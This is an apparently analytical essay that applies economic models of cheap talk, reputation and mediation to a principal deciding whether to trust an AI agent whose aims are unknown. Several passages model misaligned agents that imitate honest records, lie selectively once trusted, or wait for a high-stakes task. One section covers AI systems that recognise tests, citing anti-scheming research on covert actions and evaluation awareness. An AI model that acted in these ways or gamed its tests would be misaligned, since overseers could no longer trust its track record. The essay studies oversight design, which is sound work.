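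If a misaligned agent kept lying at this rate, the principal's probability that it is honest would typically fall to about 0.1 after 25 reports. But the agent can lie less often when its reputation is low and more often when it is trusted, and the principal cannot rule out that an honest agent was unlucky. Noise also harms honest agents, because she must treat their mistakes as possible lies. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed where truthfulness is hard to verify. Similarly, a principal could keep an adviser from profiting from her errors, without having to work out whether it is honest.

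All of this assumes that the principal eventually learns what was right. If she doesn't, even an endless record may not show whether the agent is honest. In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) consider a sender who receives a long series of signals about an unknown fact, which is either 0 or 1. Each signal is 75% accurate, and the sender sends a message after each one. An honest sender passes on every signal, while a malevolent sender reverses every one. If three quarters of the messages are "1", either the fact is 1 and the sender is honest, or the fact is 0 and the sender is malevolent. Suppose the principal starts out 60% sure that the sender is honest and thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely. However many messages arrive, she ends up 60% sure that the fact is 1 and still 60% sure that the sender is honest.

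A sender who only wants the receiver to believe "1" can imitate an honest record by sending "1" at random three quarters of the time. A record with that proportion would lower the receiver's probability that the sender is honest from 0.6 to 0.43. Cheng and Hsiaw also let receivers pay to check the facts, but deceptive equilibria remain because only some receivers choose to check in equilibrium.

### How suspicion silences an aligned agent

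The discussion so far has assumed that aligned agents tell the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asks whether they would if they too wanted to be trusted later. His opening example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. Racists would also advise against it, so candid advice would damage her reputation and lead policy makers to discount what she says on other questions. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong, even if she cares only about good policy.

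The model applies to an agent that advises on limits to its own access. Relaxing the limits is right in half the cases, and keeping them is right in the other half. The agent gets a signal of which action is right, which is 90% accurate, and then says "relax" or "keep". The principal then chooses how far to relax the limits, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Her loss is the square of the distance between her choice and the right action, so her best choice is the probability she assigns to relaxing being right. An aligned agent has the same loss. A misaligned agent always wants the limits relaxed as far as possible, unlike the misaligned agent in Sobel's model, which wants whatever is wrong. The principal's prior that the agent is aligned is now 0.8. She makes two such decisions, and after the first she learns which action was right.

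In the second and last decision, reputation no longer matters. An aligned agent reports its signal, and a misaligned agent always says "relax". If the principal hears "keep", she knows that an aligned agent sent it, and her probability that relaxing is right falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If she hears "relax", it becomes

(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) ÷ (2 − 0.8) = 0.92 ÷ 1.2 = 0.767

If she had been certain that the agent was aligned, it would have risen to 0.9.

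Suppose both types behave the same way at the first decision. Bayes' rule then determines how each message changes the agent's reputation.

| The agent says | What proves right | Her probability that it is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| "Relax" | Relaxing | 0.783 |
| "Relax" | Keeping | 0.286 |
| "Keep" | Either | 1 |

In every equilibrium of Morris's model in which the first message carries information, an agent loses trust by saying "relax" and gains trust by saying "keep", whether or not it is right. The misaligned agent must say "relax" more often than the aligned one, because otherwise doing so would not hurt its reputation and it would always say "relax".

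When an aligned agent's signal favours relaxing, honesty reduces the squared error of the first decision by (0.9 − 0.1)² − (0.9 − 0.767)², or 0.622. Saying "keep" would instead give the agent a perfect reputation, which would reduce the expected loss on the second decision by 0.015. The agent therefore tells the truth if the two decisions matter equally, but says "keep" if the second is more than about 42 times as important. This assumes that the misaligned agent cares equally about both decisions and so always says "relax".

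Any distortion by aligned agents makes further distortion more attractive. Suppose they say "keep" in a quarter of the cases where their signal favours relaxing. "Relax" is then more likely to have come from a misaligned agent, and "keep" is less reliable evidence that the signal favoured keeping. The principal chooses 0.74 after "relax" and 0.26 after "keep". The immediate benefit of honesty falls from 0.622 to 0.384, and the reputational gain from saying "keep" rises from 0.015 to 0.019. An aligned agent would now give up honesty if the second decision were 20 times as important as the first, down from 42 times.

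As "relax" loses its effect on what she does, a misaligned agent also has less reason to say it and starts to imitate the others' caution. Morris proves that when the later decision is important enough, there is no informative equilibrium in the first period, so an aligned agent that wants badly enough to distinguish itself cannot do so. In an ordinary signalling model, a stronger wish to separate helps the types separate, but the sender's loss from signalling is fixed. Here, the loss from a false "keep" is the harm it does to the decision, which shrinks as she learns to disregard the message.

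The principal loses information when the present decision is relatively unimportant, so the loss does her little harm at the time. But a trial period consists of such decisions. If she starts an agent on minor work and makes its future depend on the results, an aligned agent has a reason to avoid saying anything that a misaligned one might say.

Morris's result depends on several assumptions. If the misaligned agent wanted the opposite of whatever was right, as in Sobel's model, telling the truth would never look suspicious. If signals were perfectly accurate, the principal could treat any error as proof of misalignment, and an agent that cared enough about later decisions would be honest. The same would be true if the agent could prove afterwards what its signal was. An agent that prefers to tell the truth even when nobody believes it is also more likely to be distinguishable from a misaligned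 one, because it always has some reason not to say "keep" falsely.

### Better conduct or better information

A principal who keeps a record may get better behaviour from misaligned agents, which Morris calls the discipline effect. She may also learn which agents are misaligned, which he calls the sorting effect. He weighs these benefits against the harm done when aligned agents distort their advice, the "political correctness" of his paper's title.

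These effects can be very unequal. When the two decisions are equally important, reputation does not discipline a misaligned agent, which always says "relax". It would begin to hold back only if it cared more than about 2.1 times as much about the second decision as about the first. Sorting lowers the principal's expected loss on the second decision from 0.143 to 0.135. If concern for reputation instead reduces the first message to babbling, her loss on the first decision rises from 0.143 to 0.25, and she learns nothing about the agent to use in the second. In that case, she would do better to ignore the record, provided the agent could be sure in advance that she would.

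Discipline and sorting can also work against each other. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) models an adviser whose ability and integrity are both uncertain. If reputation matters enough, both biased and unbiased advisers may report truthfully, because errors would make them look incompetent. The principal then gets good advice and learns about the adviser's ability, but not its integrity. Suppose a skilled adviser is right 90% of the time and an unskilled one half the time. A correct report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 for skill, but only 1 for integrity, because biased and unbiased advisers report the same way and are equally likely to be skilled.

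Pavesi and Scotti show that in this setting a principal can do better if biased advisers sometimes lie now, because she can then identify and replace them. This holds when she already has good reason to think the adviser is skilled and later decisions matter much more to her than present ones. They also describe a patient who follows a doctor's current advice but changes doctor whenever the doctor recommends a treatment that a biased doctor would profit from. Under this arrangement, an unbiased doctor will never recommend that treatment, even to a patient who needs it, but a patient whose serious illnesses lie ahead still benefits.

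Their result qualifies Morris's, because an informative equilibrium always exists when reputational concerns are strong and there is some doubt about the agent's ability. A principal who wants an agent to be candid could therefore make accuracy count towards its reputation. She would learn from the record whether the agent was competent, but would need other evidence of its aims.

### Changing the stakes

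In the six-task example, the misaligned agent knew which task was worth waiting for. Suppose instead that the principal places the large task at random among the six and the agent cannot tell which it is. Each task is then worth (5 + 20) ÷ 6, or 4.17, on average. A misaligned agent that waits gives up an expected 4.17 with every honest answer and may help the principal with the large task by mistake, so it does better to lie at once. The principal learns the agent's type from the first answer, and her total expected payoff rises from 9 to 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 4.17 = 13.3. The gain disappears if the agent can recognise the large task when it comes.

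Raising the stakes gradually can have the same effect without secrecy, because an agent that waits for a later task must first help with all the earlier ones. If the stakes double each time (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the total it has given up is always 1 less than what it can take now, so it gains no more by waiting than by lying in the first task. With any slower growth, it gains less by waiting. Multiplying the stakes by 1.8 each time raises them from 1 to 18.9 in six tasks, close to the large task in the original example, and a misaligned agent would still lie in the first.

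That calculation makes the strong assumption that a misaligned agent loses as much by helping the principal as it gains by deceiving her. Many misaligned agents would not mind doing small tasks well. An agent that wants only to divert money from a large account loses nothing by keeping accurate records for a small one. With such an agent, raising the stakes gradually only postpones the theft, though it may limit the principal's early losses while she looks for better evidence.

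Economists have found reasons to start small in other settings. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Kockesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a listener who has private information about the conflict of interest. When the potential conflict is large, the only equilibrium arrangement of the kind it studies has stakes that increase over time. In the experiment in *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), subjects divided the stakes between two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The paper assumes that some people will cooperate if they think their opponent is likely enough to do so. Neither setting is quite that of a principal facing an agent of unknown aims, since the listener has the private information in the first and both players choose whether to cooperate in the second.

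### Punishments that both sides would rather drop

A principal might also threaten never to listen again to an agent that has lied. In theory, this threat can keep an agent honest even when its interests are known to conflict with hers, and let her use everything it tells her, if the truth always comes out and the future matters enough. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that she would carry out the threat. Ignoring the agent hurts them both, so after a lie both would prefer to start again. Their example is a politician who has nobody to ask but a permanent official.

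If the two parties must never reach a point at which both would rather return to another part of their arrangement, the principal can't get anything close to her best payoff. She has to compromise, and the agent can be truthful because the principal does not use the information entirely for her own benefit. In Crawford and Sobel's model, where the agent prefers higher actions than the principal does, she would choose an action somewhat above the state she has learned, though still nearer to her own ideal than to the agent's. She can get less as the agent's bias grows, but even with an extremely biased agent she does better than she would if the agent's messages carried no information.

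In their model, communication continues during credible punishments. In a version with two states, the agent keeps telling the truth after a lie, and for a time the principal sometimes takes the action the agent likes least. She keeps learning while she punishes, so she has no reason to stop early.

In Kivinen and Kuzmics's model, the agent's preferences are known from the start, which they point out separates their work from Sobel's and Morris's. A long run of truthful reports in this model is evidence that the principal's concessions are working. If she withdrew them, the same agent would begin to mislead her, and she could not have predicted this from its record.

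### Tests that an AI system recognises

Developers build a track record for an AI system before release by testing it, and many of the tests give it a chance to deceive. Each test is a small task that comes before a large one, deployment. As in the example with stakes in random order, the test's value depends on whether the system can tell it apart from deployment.

In the September 2025 paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models to consult written principles against covert action before acting. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under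 evaluation. The researchers found that awareness of being tested reduced covert action and unawareness increased it. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

How much this weakens a clean record depends on how a misaligned system recognises tests. Suppose an aligned system never misbehaves, and a misaligned one misbehaves in 20% of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does. The principal runs 20 tests and sees no misbehaviour. Her prior is again 0.6 and her threshold 0.75. The table compares two cases. In the first, a misaligned system recognises each test independently with the given probability. In the second, the tests share a feature that identifies them as tests, and the given probability is the chance that the system has learned this feature and recognises them all.

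| Chance of recognition | Posterior if it recognises each test separately | Posterior if it recognises all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.748 |
| 0.9 | 0.692 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

If recognition varies from test to test, she can compensate by running more tests. At 90% recognition, 35 clean results would take her past the threshold. But more tests hardly help if they all share a feature that reveals them as tests. If there is an even chance that a misaligned system recognises them all, the likelihood ratio of a clean record can't exceed 2 and her probability can't exceed 0.75, however many tests she runs.

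An aligned system may recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway, so recognising a test is not in itself a sign of misalignment. A principal cannot measure recognition just by counting how often a system writes that it suspects a test, because it may recognise other tests without writing so. She learns more by varying what the system believes about its situation, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did, and comparing its behaviour. If the behaviour differs, the system's record under test is a poor guide to how it behaves in real work. If she finds no difference, she can give the clean results more weight, provided that her changes altered what the system took to be at stake.

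## Go-betweens who relay the agent's words

An agent that would mislead the principal may talk more openly to someone else. This is partly why firms hire consultants to interview staff and governments send envoys to their enemies. Economists use the term "mediator" for a go-between who receives the agent's message and passes something on to the principal.

A mediator who knows only what the agent says can still help the principal if the agent's interests partly coincide with hers and the mediator has committed itself to misreporting some messages. In Crawford and Sobel's model, such a mediator can tell the principal more than the agent could credibly tell her itself. No mediator can help if every type of agent wants as much of the principal's trust as it can get, because the agent can give the mediator the same bluff it would give the principal.

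### Conflicts that a mediator cannot ease

In the running example, suppose a mediator asks the agent in confidence whether it is aligned, then advises the principal to delegate the task or drop it. The probability that the mediator advises delegating depends on whether the agent says "aligned" or "misaligned". Both types want the task, so both give whichever answer makes delegation more likely, and one type has a reason to lie unless the two probabilities are equal. If they are equal, the mediator's advice has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the principal stays at 0.6 and drops the task.

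Fey and Ramsay's *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010) reaches the same conclusion about war. In their example, two countries dispute a territory worth 1, and the first proposes a split that the second can accept or answer with war. War costs the first country 0.1. It costs the second either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only the second knows which. The first country could claim 0.1 more than its chance of winning a war, and the second would always accept. It does better on average by claiming 0.5 more than that chance, which only a high-cost opponent accepts, so war breaks out half the time. If the second country reported its costs honestly, they would avoid war. But a high-cost country keeps an extra 0.4 of the territory if the first believes its costs are low, so it tells the mediator that they are.

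Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result for disputes in which each side is uncertain only about the other's cost of fighting and either can always choose war. A mediator cannot bring about an outcome that the two sides could not have reached by talking directly, whatever its own preferences and however it conducts the talks. The parties have a reason to lie to the mediator if it will pass on what they say, and telling it the truth has no effect if it won't.

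They also examined international disputes between 1937 and 1985 and found that mediators who only carried messages had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. This is consistent with the theorem, though mediators do not enter disputes at random, and the ones they enter may be harder to settle. The kind of information involved matters more to a principal. Fey and Ramsay list resolve, ideological commitment and personal preferences among what a mediator could hardly learn except from the parties.

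### How altering some messages can help

Agents sometimes want the principal to know only roughly what they know. Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), in *Mediated Talk*, give an example with two equally likely states. If the principal is certain of the state, her best action gives the agent a payoff of 0, and the agent would gain 1 by misleading her. If she has no information, she chooses a safe action that gives the agent 2 and her 7. If she is two-thirds sure of the state, she chooses a compromise that gives the agent 5 when her best guess is right and 3 when it is wrong.

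The agent cannot produce that moderate belief by itself. It would have to send the wrong message a third of the time, but once the principal responded with the compromise, the agent would always prefer to send the right one. A mediator can produce the belief by passing on the agent's message with probability 1/3 and otherwise picking one of the two messages at random. The agent's best policy is then to always tell the mediator the truth, and the principal hears the right message two thirds of the time. The agent's average payoff rises from 2 to 4.33 and the principal's from 7 to 7.33.

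Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed the general definition of mediated communication in the 1980s. For each report the agent might make, a mediation rule sets the probability of each recommendation the principal might hear. The rule must make it best for the agent to report truthfully and for the principal to follow the recommendation, which she is free to ignore. By the revelation principle, such rules can reproduce the outcome of any conversation, with or without a go-between, so the best mediator is never worse than direct talk.

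Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, calculated how much the best mediation rule can achieve in Crawford and Sobel's model for a given agent bias. A mediator who only relays or censors the agent's messages adds nothing, because the agent could have censored them itself. When the bias is below 1/2, every optimal mediation rule adds noise.

A simple rule shows how the noise works. Suppose agents in states below a cut t say "low" and the rest say "high". The mediator passes on every "low", but changes a small share of the "high" messages to "low". The principal hears "high" only when the state is above t, so she responds with y₁ = (1 + t)/2. Call her response to "low" y₀. An agent at the cut must be indifferent between the two, so the action it wants, t + b, lies halfway between them, and

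y₀ = 2(t + b) − (1 + t)/2 = (3t + 4b − 1)/2

Her expected loss is 1/12, the loss with no talk, minus the variance of her actions. Two actions that average 1/2 have a variance of (1/2 − y₀)(y₁ − 1/2), so

loss = 1/12 − t(2 − 3t − 4b)/4

This is smallest, at b(1 − b)/3, when t = (1 − 2b)/3. For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, the rule therefore reaches the limit that Goltsman and colleagues established for any mediator.

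At b = 0.2 the cut is 0.2, and the mediator changes one "high" message in sixteen to "low". The principal hears "low" a quarter of the time. Four fifths of those messages are genuine and come from states averaging 0.1. The rest come from states averaging 0.6, so she chooses their overall average, 0.2. After "high" she chooses 0.6. Her expected loss is 0.0533, compared with 0.0608 when the agent speaks to her directly and 0.0833 when there is no communication.

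Without the altered messages, "low" would lead to an action so small that only agents in states below 0.1 would say it. The few false "low" messages raise the principal's response enough that agents in states up to 0.2 say it too. The agent also gains, because its expected loss is always b² more than hers and so falls with hers, from 0.1008 to 0.0933. An agent that did not yet know the state would therefore agree to the arrangement.

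| Bias b | One direct message | Best mediator | Best cap on the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 0.125 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0.0130 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

A mediator helps most when the bias is 1/4, the smallest bias at which direct talk fails completely. At smaller biases a mediator adds little, and Goltsman and colleagues show that below 1/8 a two-stage conversation does just as well. Between 1/8 and 1/2, no finite conversation can match the mediator, and from 1/2 upwards nothing the agent says is useful. Letting the agent choose up to a cap is always at least as good as the best mediator, so mediation mainly matters to a principal who cannot commit to accepting the agent's choice.

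Instead, the mediator has to commit in advance to how it relays messages. A mediator that wanted to help the principal would prefer to tell her whenever it heard "high". But if, before she acted, it told her which "low" messages it had altered, she would choose 0.1 after the genuine ones. Agents in states between 0.15 and 0.2 would then do better by saying "high", and the cut would move back to 0.1. The agent therefore has to believe that the mediator will not reveal the original message to the principal. Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, suggest that a disclosure algorithm fixed in advance could provide this commitment.

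### Noise without a mediator

An unreliable channel can serve the same purpose as a mediator, without the risk that a mediator will break a commitment. Blume and colleagues describe Blume, Board and Kawamura's model of "noisy talk", in which the channel usually delivers the agent's message but sometimes replaces it with a random one. At almost every level of conflict where direct talk is informative, some amount of noise improves on the best direct talk, and the right amount does as well as the best possible mediator.

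At b = 0.2 the right error rate is again one in sixteen. Suppose the messages are numbers between 0 and 1. Agents in states above 0.2 all send the number 1, and the others send a number at random. When an error replaces a message with a random number, that number is almost certainly not 1, so it looks as if an agent in a low state sent it.

Myerson's version uses a messenger pigeon that fails to arrive half the time. An agent that sends no pigeon can plausibly pretend it sent one, so silence does not reveal that it sent none. In his example, the pigeon carries useful information only if it sometimes gets lost.

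The pigeon also shows how noise could help the principal in the running example if agents were somewhat reluctant to lie. Suppose her trust is worth 1 to either type, and falsely claiming to be aligned lowers an agent's payoff by 0.55 whether or not the claim arrives. If she hears every claim and trusts it, a misaligned agent gains 0.45 by lying. In equilibrium, half the misaligned agents lie, and her average payoff is 0. Now suppose half of all claims get lost on the way, and she delegates only when one arrives. A lie now brings an agent 0.5 on average, less than the 0.55 it loses by lying, so only aligned agents make the claim. She delegates to half of them, and her average payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10, or 3. Noise lets a weaker reluctance to lie keep agents honest, though it does not create that reluctance.

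Survey researchers use the same idea. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed that people answering an embarrassing question should first roll a die in private. On a 1, 2, 3 or 4 they say whether they have the trait, and on a 5 or 6 they say whether they lack it. If everyone answers honestly, "yes" is only twice as likely from a person with the trait as from one without it. Lars Ljungqvist later showed when this protection is enough to get honest answers from people who get some satisfaction from telling the truth. In an experiment that Blume and colleagues summarise, subjects received payments for honesty that were too small to make direct questions work but large enough, in theory, for Warner's method. The method made them more truthful, but many still seemed to lie, so assuming that everyone had answered honestly would give a wrong estimate of how common a trait is.

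Noise can also make an action more informative. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) describes an executive who must decide whether to close a branch that is viable with probability 2/3. The branch manager knows whether it is viable but wants it kept open either way. He would prefer to buy new equipment only if the branch is viable, but if the executive watches what he buys, he will also buy it for a failing branch to keep it open. The executive then learns nothing, keeps the branch open and is right two thirds of the time.

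Suppose instead that she hears only from a neutral middle manager, who always says "fine" if the branch manager invests and says "fine" or "bad" with equal probability if he does not. The manager of a failing branch gets 2 by investing and keeping it open. If he does not invest, he has an equal chance of getting 3 if the branch stays open or 1 if it closes, which also averages 2. He is now willing not to invest, and the executive makes the right decision five times in six. Whitmeyer proves that when the principal has only two possible actions, limiting what she sees can, under broad conditions, serve her as well as a binding promise about how she will respond.

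### Which conflicts leave room for mediation

The agents in these examples have some reason to prefer an accurate report. Corrao and Dai study speakers whose wishes do not depend on the truth, such as a seller who wants as many sales as possible. They find that a mediator acting for the speaker can still help if the speaker would like a small change in the listener's belief but dislike a larger one in the same direction.

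In their example, a product suits either general users or specialists, and only the seller knows which. There are three possible buyers, two general users and one specialist, and each buys if the product has at least a one-in-three chance of suiting them. The buyers start out 80% sure that it suits general users, so it sells two units. If the chance that it suits specialists rose from 20% to one in three, all three would buy. If the buyers became certain that it suited specialists, only the specialist would buy.

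A platform can exploit this without inspecting the product. When the seller reports a general product, the platform announces "general" two thirds of the time and "unclear" otherwise. When the seller reports a specialist product, it announces "specialist" a third of the time and "unclear" otherwise. After "unclear", the buyers think there is a one-third chance that the product suits specialists, and all three buy. Either report brings an average of 2.33 sales, so the seller has no reason to lie. The seller loses sales when the platform announces "specialist", but without that risk it would always report a specialist product. If the platform could check the product, average sales could rise to 2.6. Corrao and Dai prove that whenever a mediator who can check the product would improve on direct talk, a mediator who cannot check does worse than one who can.

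An agent that always prefers more trust does not meet their condition, because no increase in the principal's trust displeases it. A mediator could help more if the agent wanted the principal to think it capable, but not so capable that she gave it the hardest jobs.

Mediators can also collect reports from several parties, each of whom then acts. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) consider competing firms that report to a pricing service. If the firms' costs are private, truthful reporting that affects prices is impossible. A high-cost firm wants to charge more than its rivals, but it gains less than they would from other firms' high prices because it earns less profit on each sale. If demand is private instead, communication is possible when the lowest level of demand a firm might face is far enough below the average. A firm with low demand will then accept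 lower prices from its rivals in return for learning more about what they will charge.

Using a mediator can change whether the principal benefits from learning more about the conflict of interest before she asks for advice. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, Jain and Roy (2026) study a conflict whose size neither party knows because it depends on something like future demand. Suppose the agent's bias b is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.20, and the principal's own ideal action is the same either way. If neither party learns the bias, the agent speaks as if it were 0.125, and the principal's expected loss from direct talk is 0.0365. A public forecast that revealed the bias would raise that loss to 0.0384. With the best mediator, the same forecast would lower her loss from 0.0365 to 0.0346. Jain and Roy show that under optimal mediation, she always does best to reveal the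 conflict fully.

### Go-betweens with aims of their own

Many go-betweens care what the principal decides. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, give the example of a chief executive who passes the board's information to a team leader, who passes it to the engineers. The executive and the team leader may each shape the message to suit their own performance targets. Arieli and colleagues note that Ivanov and Ambrus both added mediators to Crawford and Sobel's model.

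A go-between with a bias opposite to the agent's can sometimes replace the neutral mediator. Under the rule for b = 0.2, the go-between could be someone who wants an action 0.2 below the state. When the agent says "high", the state averages 0.6, so the go-between wants 0.4. The principal's two responses, 0.2 and 0.6, are equally far from that, so the go-between is willing to change one "high" in sixteen to "low". When the agent says "low", the go-between wants the lowest action it can get, so it passes the message on. The principal's loss is again 0.0533, even though the go-between hasn't promised to follow the rule. But the go-between would be just as willing to change one "high" in four, or none. Any small interest in the outcome could upset the arrangement, as it could in the hiring example where agents were indifferent between two statements.

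Suppose the go-between does not randomise, and the agent sends the two messages that direct talk allows at b = 0.2. The principal responds with 0.05 to "low" and 0.55 to "high". A go-between passes both messages on honestly if its bias is less than 0.25 in either direction, because the honest response is then closer to the action it prefers. If its bias is +0.3, it turns every "low" into "high", and the principal learns nothing. Moving the cut between "low" and "high" does not help, because the principal's two responses are always 0.5 apart. A message therefore gets through a chain of such go-betweens, in any order, if each bias is below 0.25 in either direction, but a single go-between above that limit blocks it.

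Honest mistakes accumulate along a chain of go-betweens. At b = 0.2, one go-between who mishears one "high" in sixteen as "low" happens to add the ideal amount of noise, and the principal's loss is 0.0533. The loss rises to 0.0545 with two such go-betweens and 0.0585 with four. With six it is 0.0622, and she would do better to speak to the agent herself. These figures assume that the agent knows how long the chain is and adjusts what it says.

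A longer chain can also make its members more careful. Arieli and colleagues assume that the sender and then each go-between publicly commit to a way of passing information on. A single go-between never benefits the sender here, because it can only restrict what gets through, but adding a second can help the sender. The first may stop distorting a message if it expects the second to distort the altered version further, in a way that would hurt the first.

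### Laboratory experiments on mediation

Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in an experiment also called *Mediated Talk*, compared direct talk with talk through a mediator that garbled messages. They chose payoffs for which, in theory, direct talk should convey nothing and mediated talk should help both sides. Senders who spoke directly revealed more than predicted in the first rounds, then drifted towards sending the same message in either state. Senders using the mediator tended to send different messages in different states, though they consistently revealed less than predicted. Payoffs were moderately higher with the mediator. The mediator did not use the best possible garbling rule, so the experiment shows that garbling can help but does not measure how much the best mediator would help.

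Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested an optimal rule in a game of conflict. They ran twelve sessions of twelve people each, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Each pair of players had 100 points to divide, and each player was privately either strong or weak. If they failed to agree, the total shrank to 70. A strong player facing a weak one took all 70, and two players of the same strength split it. Each player was strong with probability 1/2 in half the sessions and 1/3 in the rest.

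In one treatment, players sent messages to each other and then made demands. In another, they reported confidentially to a computer, which either recommended a division or refused to mediate. The computer followed a rule that *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) had derived, and players could see the rule on screen throughout. Fey and Ramsay's theorem does not apply to this game because a player's strength, unlike a private cost of fighting, affects what the opponent would get from a fight.

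Each player was equally likely to be strong or weak. If both said they were weak, the computer proposed a 50–50 split. If only one claimed to be strong, it proposed 70–30 in that player's favour five times in eight and 50–50 otherwise. If both claimed to be strong, it proposed 50–50 half the time and refused to mediate the other half. The threat of refusal discourages weak players from claiming to be strong. In theory, everyone tells the truth and accepts what the computer proposes, so players avoid conflict 87.5% of the time.

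Players were more honest with the computer. When the chance of being strong was 1/2, weak players admitted their weakness in 31% of messages to each other and 57% of messages to the computer. When it was 1/3, the figures were 30% and 64%. But they settled peacefully no more often than with direct talk, and much less often than predicted in both cases.

One reason is that the rule leaves a strong player, who does not know the opponent's type, barely willing to accept 50. If everyone is honest, the opponent has a 4/7 chance of being strong, so fighting yields an average of 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50. If weak players admit they are weak only 57% of the time and otherwise claim to be strong, fighting yields about 51. In the experiment, strong players who had reported truthfully rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals. Rejecting lowered their earnings only slightly but led to many more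 conflicts. Casella and colleagues prove that any lying, by either type, makes rejection the better choice for a truthful strong player who cares only about average earnings.

This problem is specific to rules that keep players uncertain about each other. When the chance of being strong was 1/3, the best rule did not need to conceal the opponent's strength, and a little lying should have reduced the chance of peace only slightly. Peace was still less common than predicted, partly because weak players overstated their strength and partly because some strong players said they were weak and then rejected the equal split.

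Casella and colleagues also let participants act as mediators, with no announced rule. Weak players admitted their weakness to mediators less often than to the computer: 38% of the time when the chance of being strong was 1/2, and 49% when it was 1/3. Peace was about 8 percentage points less frequent than with direct talk. The mediators earned 60 points for a successful proposal, 40 for refusing to mediate and 20 for a proposal that a player rejected, so they had some reason to refuse when both players claimed to be strong. But when strong and weak players were equally common, they refused only 36% of such pairs, while the computer's rule was to refuse half. A weak player therefore risked less by claiming to be strong to a human mediator.

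## Third parties with their own information and interests

A go-between who knows only what the agent says cannot help the principal if every agent claims to be aligned, but a reporter that has worked with the agent or examined its records may be able to help. In the delegation example, such a reporter's saying "aligned" tripled the principal's odds that the agent was aligned, assuming the reporter passed on what it had found. The reporter might not do so if it cares what the principal does next, if the agent pays it, or if the agent can harm it.

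### A reporter who only wants agreement

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, studied third parties who try to prevent a fight by telling one side how determined the other is. He calls them mediators, but they count as reporters here because they have their own sources, such as intelligence services.

In Kydd's model, two sides dispute something worth 1. The holder has 0.6 of it, and the challenger may be ready to fight for more. In Kydd's illustrations, the holder would win a fight with probability 0.4 and lose 0.3 through the fighting, so a fight is worth 0.1 to it. For the challenger, a fight is worth 0.6 minus a loss that only the challenger knows and that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. A challenger whose loss would be below 0.2 is resolved, meaning it would rather fight than accept the present division. The holder proposes a new division, and the challenger accepts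 it or fights.

Before the proposal, the reporter receives a signal of whether the challenger is resolved or weak, which is right 60% of the time. The reporter then tells the holder "resolved" or "weak". The reporter loses 0.3 if there is a fight, and values the holder's share β times as much as the holder does. A reporter with β = 0 only wants to avoid a fight.

If the holder believes the reporter, it makes a larger concession after hearing "resolved".

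| What the reporter's signal shows | What it says | Share the holder keeps | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | "Weak" | 0.500 | 20% |
| Weak | "Resolved" | 0.417 | 3% |
| Resolved | "Weak" | 0.500 | 30% |
| Resolved | "Resolved" | 0.417 | 5% |

Saying "resolved" makes a fight less likely whatever the signal is. A reporter with β = 0 therefore always says it, so the holder ignores it even when it is true.

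A reporter that shares the holder's interests also dislikes needless concessions. When its signal indicates weakness, its expected payoff is 0.480β − 0.060 if it reports "weak" and 0.416β − 0.010 if it reports "resolved", so it tells the truth only if β is above 0.78. When its signal indicates resolve, it tells the truth only if β is below 1.38. Above 1.38, it would urge the holder to stand firm even where the holder, knowing the same facts, would concede. Kydd proves that both limits are always positive when the report can affect the offer, so an unbiased reporter (β = 0) is never credible in this role.

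Both limits of the credible range are proportional to the reporter's own loss from a fight. If that loss were 0.15 instead of 0.3, the range would run from 0.39 to 0.69, and a reporter with β = 1 would be too belligerent to be credible. The holder should therefore look for a reporter that weighs the prize against the fighting roughly as the holder does, not just one that is friendly.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri asked why the envoy was telling him this and said the British would not fight. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to believe it even if it were false. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy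 Viktor Chernomyrdin told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Russia was known to favour Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

The cases fit the model but do not test it. NATO had been bombing Serbia for about three months by then, which gave Milosevic other reasons to settle. Kydd cites a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the invasion threat mattered little. He also cites a statistical study by Patrick Regan in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones.

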